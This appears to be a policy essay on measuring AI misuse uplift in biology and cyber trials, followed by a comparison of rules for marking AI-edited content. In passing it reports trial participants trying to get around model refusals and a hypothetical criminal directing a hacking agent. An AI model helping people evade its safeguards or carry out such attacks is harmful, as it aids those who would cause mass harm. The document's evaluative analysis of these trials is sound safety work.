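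Let *p₀* be the share of people who succeed at a task without the model and *p₁* the share who succeed with it. Uplift can mean the difference, *p₁* − *p₀*, or the ratio, *p₁* ÷ *p₀*.

The ratio and the difference can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model raises success at a hard task from 1% to 2%, and another raises success at an easier task from 40% to 60%. The first model has the larger ratio (2 versus 1.5), but the second has the larger difference (20 percentage points versus 1). If 1,000 people attempt each task, the first model adds 10 successes and the second adds 200.

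The difference is the better measure for counting successes. The expected extra harm is the number of attempts times the difference times the harm per success. If a success at the hard task hurts a hundred times as many people as a success at the other task, the hard task's 10 extra successes hurt more people than the other task's 200. A ratio doesn't show how many people will be hurt, but it is useful when nobody knows how many people are trying. If a country already faces a small yearly risk of a certain attack, a ratio of 2 means that the risk has doubled.

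The ratio has another advantage when a task has many steps. If a project has ten steps that must all work, and a model raises the chance of completing each one from 70% to 80%, the chance of completing all ten nearly quadruples, from about 2.8% to 10.7%. If the project also has a step that the model does not help with, such as obtaining equipment, and one person in ten manages it, both success rates fall to a tenth of what they were. The ratio stays at 3.8, but the difference drops from about 8 percentage points to less than 1. A trial that leaves out such a step can therefore still give the right ratio, if the step is equally hard for both groups, but it will greatly overstate the difference.

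The baseline also limits how high a ratio can go. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 2.5 from a baseline of 40%, but it can reach 100 from a baseline of 1%. This matters for at least one threshold that a company has used.

### OpenAI's trial and its disputed statistics

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a model, then compare the results. The first large public trial was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five research questions, and experts who did not know which participants had used the model marked the answers out of 10.

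Access to the model raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the experts and by 0.25 among the students. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant and described the uplift as at most mild. The experts' larger gain does not show that experts benefit more, because they used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students spent some time trying to get around refusals.

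OpenAI's finding of no significance depends on a correction for multiple tests. A researcher who tests many things will find some "significant" results by luck, so statisticians often demand stronger evidence from each test. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected to the correction and pointed out that each of the four groups had only 25 people. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the correction was the core of the public criticism.

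The critics had the stronger argument. Statistical corrections like OpenAI's guard against announcing an effect that does not exist, which is the right priority for somebody selling a drug. For a warning system, missing a real effect is the worse mistake, as OpenAI acknowledged in its discussion of the results. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old, but the later trials also have small samples.

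### Anthropic's trial and a threshold out of reach

In May 2025, Anthropic described a trial in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

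The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the same marking scheme. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that figure to rule out danger and released it with stricter protections.

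No model could have achieved a fivefold uplift from a baseline of 25%, though, because that would require a score of 125%. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, an online commentary on the release, makes this objection and quotes a reply, apparently from Anthropic, that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, the alternative threshold was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible gain from 25% is 75 points. In that case, no result could have triggered the part of the test meant to signal clear danger. In practice the decision rested on judgement and on Anthropic's other tests, which was probably better than relying on these thresholds.

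The 2.53 ratio is also highly uncertain. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points either side of both averages, so the uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). Both averages are unlikely to be off by the full margin in opposite directions, but the ratio depends strongly on a low baseline that the researchers measured on about nine people.

These figures are also scores, not success rates. Every participant's plan, in every group, contained at least one critical failure. If success means a plan that would work, nobody succeeded with or without the model, so the ratio of success rates is undefined. Partial credit gives researchers something to measure, but it assumes that a plan scoring 63% brings a person closer to doing harm than one scoring 25%. That assumption seems reasonable, but nobody knows how much closer the higher-scoring plan brings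 them.

### In the laboratory

Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble a virology workflow, using harmless materials and receiving only safety training. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers.

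The main result was that 4 of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Success rates were so low because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without the models and 40% with them. Specialists and practised forecasters had predicted 12% without and 27% with. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

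The smaller results, however, suggest that the models helped somewhat. On one basic task, 68.8% of people succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also devised a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that the AI models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

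The volunteers' behaviour helps explain why the gain was modest. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the one task where the researchers could analyse the effect of heavier model use, people who used the models more did no better. Over the eight weeks, model users came to think the models were helping them less. The models also often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners would have trouble noticing the errors.

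Tests done on a computer give a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" on benchmark questions and coding exercises. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, a ratio of roughly 3.4. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which divides each group's chance of being right by its chance of being wrong and then compares the results. It always exceeds the plain ratio when a model helps. Anthropic's 2.53 is a different quantity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

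| Trial | What the score measures | Without a model | With a model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Marks for a written plan | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.5 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Correct answers on a computer | About 5% | Over 17% | About 12 points | About 3.4 |
| Hong and colleagues, one basic task | Success in a laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 |
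| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks | Success in a laboratory | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The second and third rows show the pattern from the invented example in real data. The differences are nearly equal, but one ratio is almost three times the other.

The table also shows uplift shrinking as the tests move from written tasks to laboratory work. The laboratory trial does not settle how much help models give, because it tested beginners using models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, and they expect both the models and people's skill with them to improve. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

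Anthropic has continued to run its own trials. The contents list of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, includes two, one of them on writing virology protocols. According to *Section 2* of hugobowne's summary of the card, participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 for those using its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. This result still measures written work, and no public trial appears to have repeated the laboratory experiment with models of that strength.

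### Thresholds for novices and for experts

The companies decide what level of uplift is dangerous based on who is being helped, and most of them distinguish beginners from experts.

Anthropic based its decision on Opus 4 on its threshold for beginners. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that this threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them. Once Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 met the threshold, it added software that monitors conversations in real time and blocks a narrow class of answers.

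Anthropic has a separate threshold for experts, CB-2, which concerns weapons that nobody has made before. Anthropic rewrote the policy that contains it, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in February 2026 and had revised it three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the third of these revisions changed CB-2. The threshold had concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

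This seems to change the question being asked, though Anthropic calls it a clarification. The old wording would have counted a model that could make a competent team much faster and more likely to succeed, even if the model fell well short of the world's best specialist. The test is now whether the model can replace a person, so ordinary assistance to people who are already skilled no longer counts.

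OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) also has two levels. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it could complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sorts people by their resources instead of their training. A model reaches its weapons threshold if the help it gives actors with low to medium resources increases expected harm on a severe scale.

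It makes sense to consider beginners and experts separately. Beginners are numerous and almost always fail, so the concern is that a model could give them a better chance of succeeding. Experts are few and might already be able to do something dangerous, so for them it matters more whether a model makes possible something nobody can do now.

The beginners' threshold is testable in principle, but the experts' threshold is not, because a trial would require people to try to make an unprecedented weapon. Companies use substitutes, such as interviews by specialists and questions about unusual but harmless biology. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it did not know how scores on its questions related to the threat or where to set a pass mark, and that nobody had yet measured how well human experts would do.

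Developers do not have to withhold a model from everybody when it crosses a threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has added safeguards that stop it performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. The two forms have the same underlying capability but differ in how much help they give users.

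### What counts as "without the model"

Uplift depends as much on the baseline as on the model, and the baseline changes over time. If the best tools otherwise available include other companies' models, evaluators are comparing each new release with earlier ones.

If 10% of people can do some dangerous task using only the internet, and four successive models raise this to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, each model adds five points to the previous rate, and the relative increase shrinks from 50% to 20%. Every company can truthfully report that its model adds little to what is already on the market, even though the fourth model triples the success rate people had with only the internet.

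Both comparisons are useful. Someone deciding whether to withhold one particular model should consider what people could get elsewhere, since refusing a request achieves nothing if a free model will answer it. A law that applies to a whole industry needs the other comparison, or each company can excuse itself by pointing at the rest. California's legislature chose well in SB 53, which excuses only information available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot rely on what a rival's chatbot would have said. OpenAI reached a similar result by setting its baseline for novices at the tools available in 2021.

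However, a baseline without AI is getting harder to measure. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines for their internet group, and four of its 76 members still reported occasionally using AI tools for study. Volunteers may also have picked up ways of learning from a chatbot, and blocking websites does not remove those. A similar problem will arise under SB 53. If a model writes a tutorial and somebody posts it on a public website, it is not obvious whether the information now has a source other than a foundation model.

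### Rare successes and small groups

When success would be catastrophic, even a very low success rate matters, and small trials can't rule one out. If 10 people try something and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using the conventional 95% standard. If 77 people all fail, it could still be nearly 4%, which would mean about 40 successes if a thousand people tried.

For the invented models, a trial needs a little under 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 60% at the usual level of significance. To detect the rise from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 in each group. The largest trial of this kind, by Hong and colleagues, had 153 people in total and took eight weeks. So a trial of affordable size will tend to find uplift where success is already common and miss it where success is rare, even though rare successes matter more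 for a law about disasters.

Researchers can partly address this by measuring progress through the steps, as Hong and colleagues did, since many more people complete step four than step ten. They can also report the upper end of the plausible range instead of only testing whether an effect is significant. An upper limit of 2.62 is more useful to a regulator than a finding of no significant difference, because it shows how large the effect could be and still fit the data. But that limit is informative only to the extent that the people in the trial resemble the people regulators worry about. A determined attacker may work for longer than eight weeks, and may be better at getting answers out of a model than an undergraduate with four hours of training.

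### Agents, and attacks that are only cheaper

All these trials assume that a person does the task and a model helps. That assumption is weakening, because models now work as agents that take many actions towards a goal with little direction. In the Mythos Preview trial, an arm labelled "agentic Mythos Preview" had the highest average score (0.68), according to hugobowne. If a model does as well alone as it does with a beginner, comparing people with and without the model tests the model, and calling the result uplift attributes the model's work to the person.

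OpenAI's framework allows for this by putting a model that could complete the whole process unaided at its highest level. SB 53 handles it less well outside weapons. Suppose a criminal sets an agent to break into companies' networks, reads its progress reports twice a day and sometimes changes its target. The help does not count as "expert-level assistance", because the Act confines that to weapons. Whether the attack counts as the model's own conduct depends on whether the criminal's supervision is "meaningful" oversight. If it is, the incident is not a catastrophic risk under the Act, however much damage it does. Oddly, closer supervision by the attacker makes it easier for the agent's developer to argue that the definition does not apply.

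Cyberattacks are a second problem, and there is evidence on them from outside the laboratory. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports a 24 November warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

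A trial that counts successes per attempt could miss such a change. Suppose one attempt in 200 succeeds, with or without AI, and AI cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth. An attacker who could afford 200 attempts, and expected one success, can now afford 2,000 and expect ten. The difference in success rate is 0 and the ratio is 1, so both formulas give no uplift, although the expected number of victims has risen tenfold.

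The solution is to measure what a person can achieve with a fixed amount of time or money instead of in a single attempt. Some trials partly do this already. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts within the eight weeks and found that people with models finished the one basic task about six days sooner. OpenAI recorded how long its participants took and found no time savings. Google DeepMind refers to expected harm, which could in principle also account for the number of attempts, if the company estimates it.

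The UK finding also bears on what kind of help the law should cover. Thresholds for experts require something unprecedented, and nothing in these attacks was. Each may have involved only routine assistance that any single user could have obtained elsewhere with more patience. New York's first draft would have suited these attacks better than the law that takes effect in January, because it tested whether a developer's activities made a harm "substantially easier or more likely", and the attacks had become easier. The draft also covered a model that acted with "limited" human intervention, so two progress reports a day would probably not have put an attack outside its scope.

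## The same edits under different rules

Misuse evaluators compare what people achieve with and without a model, so it matters little to them whether the model corrected a plan or wrote it. The rules on marking, book disclosure and copyright depend on what the AI system did, and they often differ on the same edit.

The table below shows how four sets of rules treat six operations. It assumes that a person supplied the original text or photograph and that the model did only what the person asked.

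| Operation | EU draft, May 2026 | EU final, July 2026 | Amazon | US copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | No mark | No mark | No declaration | Nothing to disclaim |
| Translating a text | Mark | No mark | Declare | Probably disclaim the new wording |
| Summarising a text | Mark | Mark | Apparently declare | Probably disclaim the new wording |
| Colourising a photograph | Mark | No mark | Unclear | Probably disclaim the colours |
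| Removing a person from a photograph | Mark | Mark if this changes meaning and substance | Unclear | Unclear, as the filled-in patch may be trivial |
| Drafting from a person's outline, which the person then rewrites | Mark the draft | Mark the draft | Declare | Disclaim whatever is left of the draft |

Amazon's definitions work badly for photographs. If an author took the picture, colourising it with AI looks like a way to "improve" her own work, which needs no declaration. If she found it in an archive, neither she nor an AI tool created the picture, so it fits neither definition.

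In 1987, during a dispute over colourised Hollywood films, the US Copyright Office decided to register a colourised version only if people had made numerous colour choices from an extensive range. Someone who lets a model choose the colour of a coat in a photograph has made no such choice, so presumably nobody owns the colours, though the original photograph keeps whatever protection it had. Similarly, a novelist who uses a model to translate her book may have no rights in the model's choice of words, but she can still stop others from selling the translation because it is based on her novel.

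In the last row, the provider must mark the draft when the model produces it, but the European Commission (2026) does not specify how much a person must rewrite a draft before it no longer counts as AI-generated.

### California exempts a short list of edits

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) has much the same aim as the EU's marking duty and took effect on 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duties began. It required companies whose generative systems had more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that the systems "created". The Act had no exemption for edits, but it left unclear whether a retouched photograph counted as created.

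The legislature rewrote the Act about eight weeks later. The new version, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September and covers generative systems of any size that the public in California can use. Providers must now mark content that their systems created or altered, "except by minor modification". The text published by CalMatters (2026) defines a minor modification as sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, removing noise, converting the file format, or changing the brightness, contrast or colour. The mark must also record whether the system created the content or altered it.

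According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the legislature also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Senator Becker, justified the change by arguing that visible labels create "a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic".

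The Act also suspends its duties until 2029 for systems that work mainly as "assistive technology", meaning tools for people with disabilities rather than software that assists writers in general.

### China exempts almost nothing from marking

China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) require providers to attach an unobtrusive mark to content that users have "produced or edited" with their services. The provisions cover text style conversion and image restoration, among other technologies. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 2025, require the mark to go in the file's metadata and contain no exemption for editing.

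The 2025 Measures may not cover a holiday photograph with one stranger removed, because they define their subject as content "generated or synthesized" with AI and leave out the word "edited". OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an analysis of the first ten months of enforcement, treats the hidden mark as required on all AI-generated content, whether or not the content could confuse anyone.

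Providers must add visible labels where a service might confuse or mislead the public, for example by imitating a human writer, changing a person's identifying features or "significantly" altering content. OCPL points out that the rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing. A user can also ask for output without the visible label if the provider keeps a log for at least six months. China has therefore dropped the line between assistive and generative use for marks but uses something close to it for visible labels.

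| Operation | California: mark | China: mark | China: visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Text not covered | Apparently required | Probably not |
| Translating a text | Text not covered | Apparently required | Unclear |
| Summarising a text | Text not covered | Required | Unclear |
| Colourising a photograph | Apparently exempt, as a change to colour | Apparently required | If it might mislead |
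| Removing a person from a photograph | Required | Apparently required | If it might mislead |
| Drafting from an outline | Text not covered | Required | If it might mislead |

The regulator has begun to enforce these rules against companies that make editing software. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) reports that in April the regulator issued warnings and ordered corrections over the video-editing app Jianying and two other services. The complaint was about synthetic content without proper labels, so the case does not establish whether an ordinary edit needs a label.

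### Disagreements that purposes explain

Many of the differences between the columns are justified. If a photographer removes a rival from a picture of a party meeting, he keeps his copyright in the photograph under American law, while EU law requires the edited picture to be marked. Both results are right, because whether he owns the copyright and whether the picture deceives people depend on different facts.

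The same goes for a manager who has a model summarise her own report. The system chose the words, so she probably has no copyright in them. Her lack of copyright is no reason to think the summary misleads her colleagues, so the EU must have a different reason for having it marked.

Amazon's answers are harder to interpret because its guidelines do not explain what the declarations are for. Treating translations as AI-generated might serve readers, protect Amazon from legal claims or help it manage its catalogue. Without a stated purpose, it is unclear whether Amazon and the Commission disagree about translation or are answering different questions.

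These differences are not an argument against drawing a line within any one set of rules, but they make it unsafe to assume that "assistive" means the same thing in another. For example, knowing that a translated novel needs no mark in the EU doesn't help a publisher decide what to tell Amazon.

### Disagreements within one purpose

Disagreement between rules is more damaging when the rules have the same purpose. In May, the European Commission (2026) required marks for four common operations, including translation. Ten weeks later it exempted them under the same article and the same definition of standard editing, so the definition does little to determine how they should be classified.

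The Commission listed translation as an example of standard editing or minor alteration, a classification based on what translation is rather than on what marking it costs. The reversal could still reflect cost, since businesses had complained about the burden of marking. But the Commission has a separate way to excuse providers when marking costs too much for what it achieves, and it used this for car navigation systems and some technical documents, not for translation.

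The EU and California also disagree, and each now exempts edits that the other does not. The European Commission requires a mark when a model changes a person's skin colour, whereas SB 1000 exempts any "change to" colour. A court might hesitate to call a change of skin colour minor, but the definition contains no separate test of size. The Commission exempts removing dust spots and red-eye, and neither is on California's list. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the three academics who chaired the EU working group on marking as saying that the European rules "are aligned with" the Californian Act, but they said so before SB 1000 passed and were speaking of a code that mostly concerns marking techniques.

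Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's August guide to Article 50, lists converting black-and-white photographs to colour as exempt in one row and not exempt in the next. It also wrongly lists translations as not exempt. These errors look like leftovers from the May draft, so they are better evidence of confusion over the reversal than of a deep difficulty with the line.

### The argument against the line

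Somebody who thinks that these conflicts are unavoidable could argue as follows:

1. Regulators should treat like cases alike.
2. The amount that an AI system contributes to a work varies continuously, from a comma to a whole chapter.
3. Many edits that are each exempt can add up to a change that would not be exempt.
4. So a line between assistive and generative use treats like cases differently.

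Few people would deny the first premise, that like cases should be treated alike, but it is incomplete. H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, observed in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that it gives no guidance until somebody decides which similarities matter. Two photographs are alike for preventing deception if they create the same false belief, and alike for copyright if the photographers made similar creative choices. The premise therefore has to be applied to one law at a time, so disagreements between laws that are explained by their different purposes do not support the argument.

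The premise about continuity is true of the number of words changed. A model can change 1% of the words in an essay, or 2%, or 75%, and no percentage stands out as the point where editing ends. But the number of words changed doesn't determine how much the meaning changes. Deleting the single word "not" from a sentence reverses its claim, while replacing 50 words with close synonyms may change nothing that a reader would act on. A test based on meaning therefore has some natural breaks, though it also has borderline cases, such as the student's deleted "perhaps".

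### What legal theory says about vague lines

Even where contributions vary continuously, that is a weak objection to drawing a line, because it applies to most of the law. A person can vote on her 18th birthday but not the day before, although she has barely changed.

Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly applies to cars. Officials have to use judgement in debatable cases such as roller skates, which Hart called the "penumbra", but the rule is still useful against cars. The EU's exemption is similar. Both versions of the guidelines exempt grammar correction and require marks for summaries and model-drafted text, and only the other three operations in the table are uncertain.

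Borderline cases arise more often here than under Hart's rule against vehicles in a park. Few people arrive at a park with an object that might or might not be a vehicle, but requests to "tidy this up" are among the most common that people make of language models, and the Commission's definition is least clear about them.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave another reason for caution in his 1958 reply to an article in which Hart had used the same example. He imagined that some patriots wanted to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the ban on vehicles was meant to cover it. Grammar correction raises a similar problem. It is the clearest example of assistance, yet when Claude Haiku reversed a student's argument while correcting grammar, it misled readers as badly as if it had written the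 sentence from scratch.

Timothy Endicott defends vague laws more directly in *Vagueness in Law* (2000), arguing that vagueness is unavoidable in law and compatible with the rule of law. He argues elsewhere that precision can be arbitrary too. A child neglect statute that specified how many minutes a parent may leave a child alone, for instance, would excuse some neglect and punish some sensible parents. A 25% limit on the share of words an edit may change would be arbitrary in the same way, since it would exempt the deleted "not" and catch the 50 harmless synonyms.

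His defence works best where an official can hear both sides before deciding. It helps chatbot providers less, because their software has to classify every answer immediately.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers work out in advance, from standards, whose content is left to whoever applies them. Rules cost more to write but less to apply, so the case for a rule is stronger the more often it will be applied. Let *K* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* the saving per application, *e* the cost of the extra errors it causes per application, and *n* the number of applications. The rule is better when *n* × (*s* − *e*) is greater than *K*. If *K* is €2 million, *s* is 5 cents and *e* is 1 cent, the rule pays for itself after 50 million applications. A chatbot that applied the rule to 100 million requests a day would reach that in 12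 hours.

By this reasoning, the Commission was wrong to choose a standard for marking. Whether an alteration is substantial "requires a case-specific assessment", and providers have to make that assessment at enormous scale. California's list is a rule and takes much less work to apply. But Kaplow also stressed that a rule's accuracy depends on how detailed it is, and California's is crude. It requires a mark if a generative tool erases a man at the edge of a photograph, but not if the tool crops him out, although in both cases viewers won't know he was there. If such errors do enough harm, *e* exceeds *s*, and no number of applications makes the rule worthwhile.

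None of these writers offers much help with translation. The definition mentions meaning, style and intent but gives no rule for which of them decides when they conflict. If the Commission had chosen between comparing words and comparing meaning, every faithful translation would have fallen clearly on the same side. A translation is therefore not a borderline case in Hart's sense, because nobody doubts that the text has been translated enough.

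### How exempt edits add up

The premise about accumulation is the strongest of the three. Suppose a writer repeatedly asks a model to polish an essay, and each round changes 3% of the words at random. No single round amounts to a rewrite, but after *r* rounds the share of the original words that have changed is 1 − 0.97^*r*, or about 26% after 10 rounds and 46% after 20.

Whether the provider ever has to mark the text depends on what it compares each result with. Article 50(2) refers to "the input data provided by the deployer", and in the twentieth round of edits, that most naturally means the result of the nineteenth. On that reading, each comparison starts afresh and the change is always 3%. The provider could instead treat the whole conversation as one edit, but that fails if the writer switches to another company's program. The European Commission says providers do not have to keep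 a full record of where content came from and how people have modified it.

A sharper threshold would not solve this. If the law required a mark once 25% of the words had changed, the essay would cross the limit in the tenth round when measured against the first version, and never when measured against the previous one. The problem comes from the choice of baseline rather than from vagueness, so defences of vague lines don't address it. Two writers can end up with the same essay, one through a single request for a rewrite and the other through 20 requests for polishing, and only the first essay would carry a mark, even though readers of both would be in the same position.

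The same can be done to a photograph in fewer steps. An editor could take an old black-and-white picture of a minister facing a crowd, delete the background, blur the one bystander left and colourise the rest. All three operations are on the European Commission's exempt list, and the result could pass for a recent picture of the minister at a quiet private meeting. An authority could reply that the guidelines also require marks for "any other substantial alteration", but if a different program made each edit, no single provider made a substantial alteration.

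The conclusion that the line treats like cases differently therefore holds for the EU's exemption, at least if the comparison starts afresh with each request. It is less true of California's, because a list of permitted kinds of edit limits the changes that repeated edits can produce. Repeated sharpening will not add a new person to a photograph, although cropping and recolouring together can mislead people quite badly.

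American copyright law mostly considers edits together. An examiner looks at the finished work and can ask how the applicant made all of it, so small contributions add up in the applicant's favour. Kent Keirsey, for example, obtained a registration by making one selection after another.

China's hidden marks avoid the problem if they really do apply to every edit, because then there are no exempt edits to add up. But a file with a corrected comma carries the same kind of mark as a file that a model wrote. The marks are also easy to lose. OCPL notes that a screenshot can strip the metadata, and platforms then have to rely on detection. It also notes that commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-made images but only 55% when AI had edited part of a genuine one.

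## Criteria that could replace or sharpen the line

The line between assistive and generative use is a proxy for facts that are harder to observe, such as whether an edit deceives anyone or whether a person made the creative choices. Lawmakers could base rules on those facts directly. Six criteria already appear in law or practice, and each suits a different purpose.

| Criterion | Who has to observe it | When | Job it suits |
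|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the output changes the meaning of the input | The AI provider's software, or the user | When the system returns the output | Marking; tracing who made a statement unlawful |
| Whether a person determined the expression | A copyright examiner or a court | After somebody finishes the work | Copyright |
| What the audience will believe | The publisher or platform | Before publication | Preventing deception |
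| How much the system adds to people's ability to do harm | The developer or an outside laboratory | Before release, then repeatedly | Decisions about release and safeguards |
| Whether a named person reviewed the result and answers for it | The publisher, with a regulator checking | Before publication | Responsibility for accuracy |
| How people and tools made the content | Each tool that handles it | At every step | Evidence for the other five |

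### Change of meaning

Suppose a landlord writes that tenants may keep a cat with written permission and asks a model to shorten the notice. It returns "Tenants may keep a cat." The edit removed three words and gave every tenant a right the landlord had not granted. Someone has to compare the two versions to catch the change.

Better models should make the comparison easier. They make fewer accidental changes, and a provider can have a second model check whether one version could be true while the other is false. The landlord's notice fails that check, because only one version allows a tenant to keep a cat without permission.

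Even small error rates produce many mistakes when a provider handles many edits. Suppose it handles 100 million a day, 2% of them change the meaning, and its checker catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Each day the provider would correctly mark 1.8 million texts, miss 200,000 and mark 980,000 harmless ones, so about a third of its marks would be mistakes. The landlord can spot a change in meaning more easily than the provider can, because he knows what he meant. Software that showed him each change and asked him to accept it would prevent many of these errors, provided he read the changes.

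Someone can avoid a mark by putting the new meaning into the input. If a landlord types a lie about a tenant in clumsy English and asks a model to polish it, the output means the same as the input and needs no mark. That is correct about what the AI system changed, but it does not protect readers from lies that people write themselves. The landlord can also avoid a mark by spreading a large change over many small requests, unless the provider compares the result with the first version.

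### Who determined the expression

A songwriter hums a tune into her phone and asks a music model for an orchestral version. She wrote the melody, and the model generated the instrumentation and most of the harmony. Nobody can tell this from the finished track. To find out, an examiner would have to rely on her to supply the recording and her instructions.

Better models return something good enough to keep from a vague request, so many people will have less reason to make detailed choices. But a model that accepts a hummed tune, a sketch or a gesture also gives people more ways to determine the expression than a typed prompt does. This criterion remains meaningful in both cases, though a smaller share of works may meet it.

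Better models also make it easier to fake drafts. Someone who generated a finished song could ask the same model for three rougher versions, with a wrong note or two, and present them as her earlier drafts. Courts that look for records of the creative process, as a Chinese court did when it rejected the butterfly chair claim for lack of them, will need to ask when the files were made as well as what they contain.

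This criterion suits copyright, which exists to reward such choices, but it is a poor guide to deception.

### What the audience will believe

An estate agent can use one AI tool to put a sofa in an empty living room and to remove an electricity pylon from the view. Most buyers know that the sofa is not for sale with the house, but they will assume the view is real. The agent knows this before she publishes the photographs, but the company that made the tool does not.

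The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, applies a test like this whether or not anyone used AI. Article 35(1)(k) concerns images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The largest platforms and search engines can mark such items prominently and give users an easy way to declare them. The European Commission says this covers media generated or manipulated with AI "or by any other tool". If somebody uses ordinary editing software to slow down a recording of a minister until she sounds drunk, the AI Act does not require a label, but a platform could mark the recording under this provision.

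Platforms have to reduce serious risks but may do so without using this provision, because *Article 35* lists it among measures that their responses "may include, where applicable". The provision also seems to cover only generated or manipulated items. It would then exclude a genuine photograph of an old flood posted as if it showed yesterday's, although that misleads people just as much.

The test does not mention any technology, so it still applies as models improve, and it covers more content as they make more content convincing. Its weak point is the choice of audience. The European Commission does not expect deployers to consider how others might spread a deep fake beyond the audience the deployers could reasonably foresee. A campaign could therefore post a convincing fake on a members-only page where everybody recognises the joke, and wait for a member to repost it.

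### Labels about process and labels about effect

A label can describe how the content was made or warn that it may mislead. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, call these process-based and harm-based labels and compared them in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. The policy paper *Labeling AI-Generated Content* argues that policymakers and platforms should decide what a label is meant to achieve before they design it.

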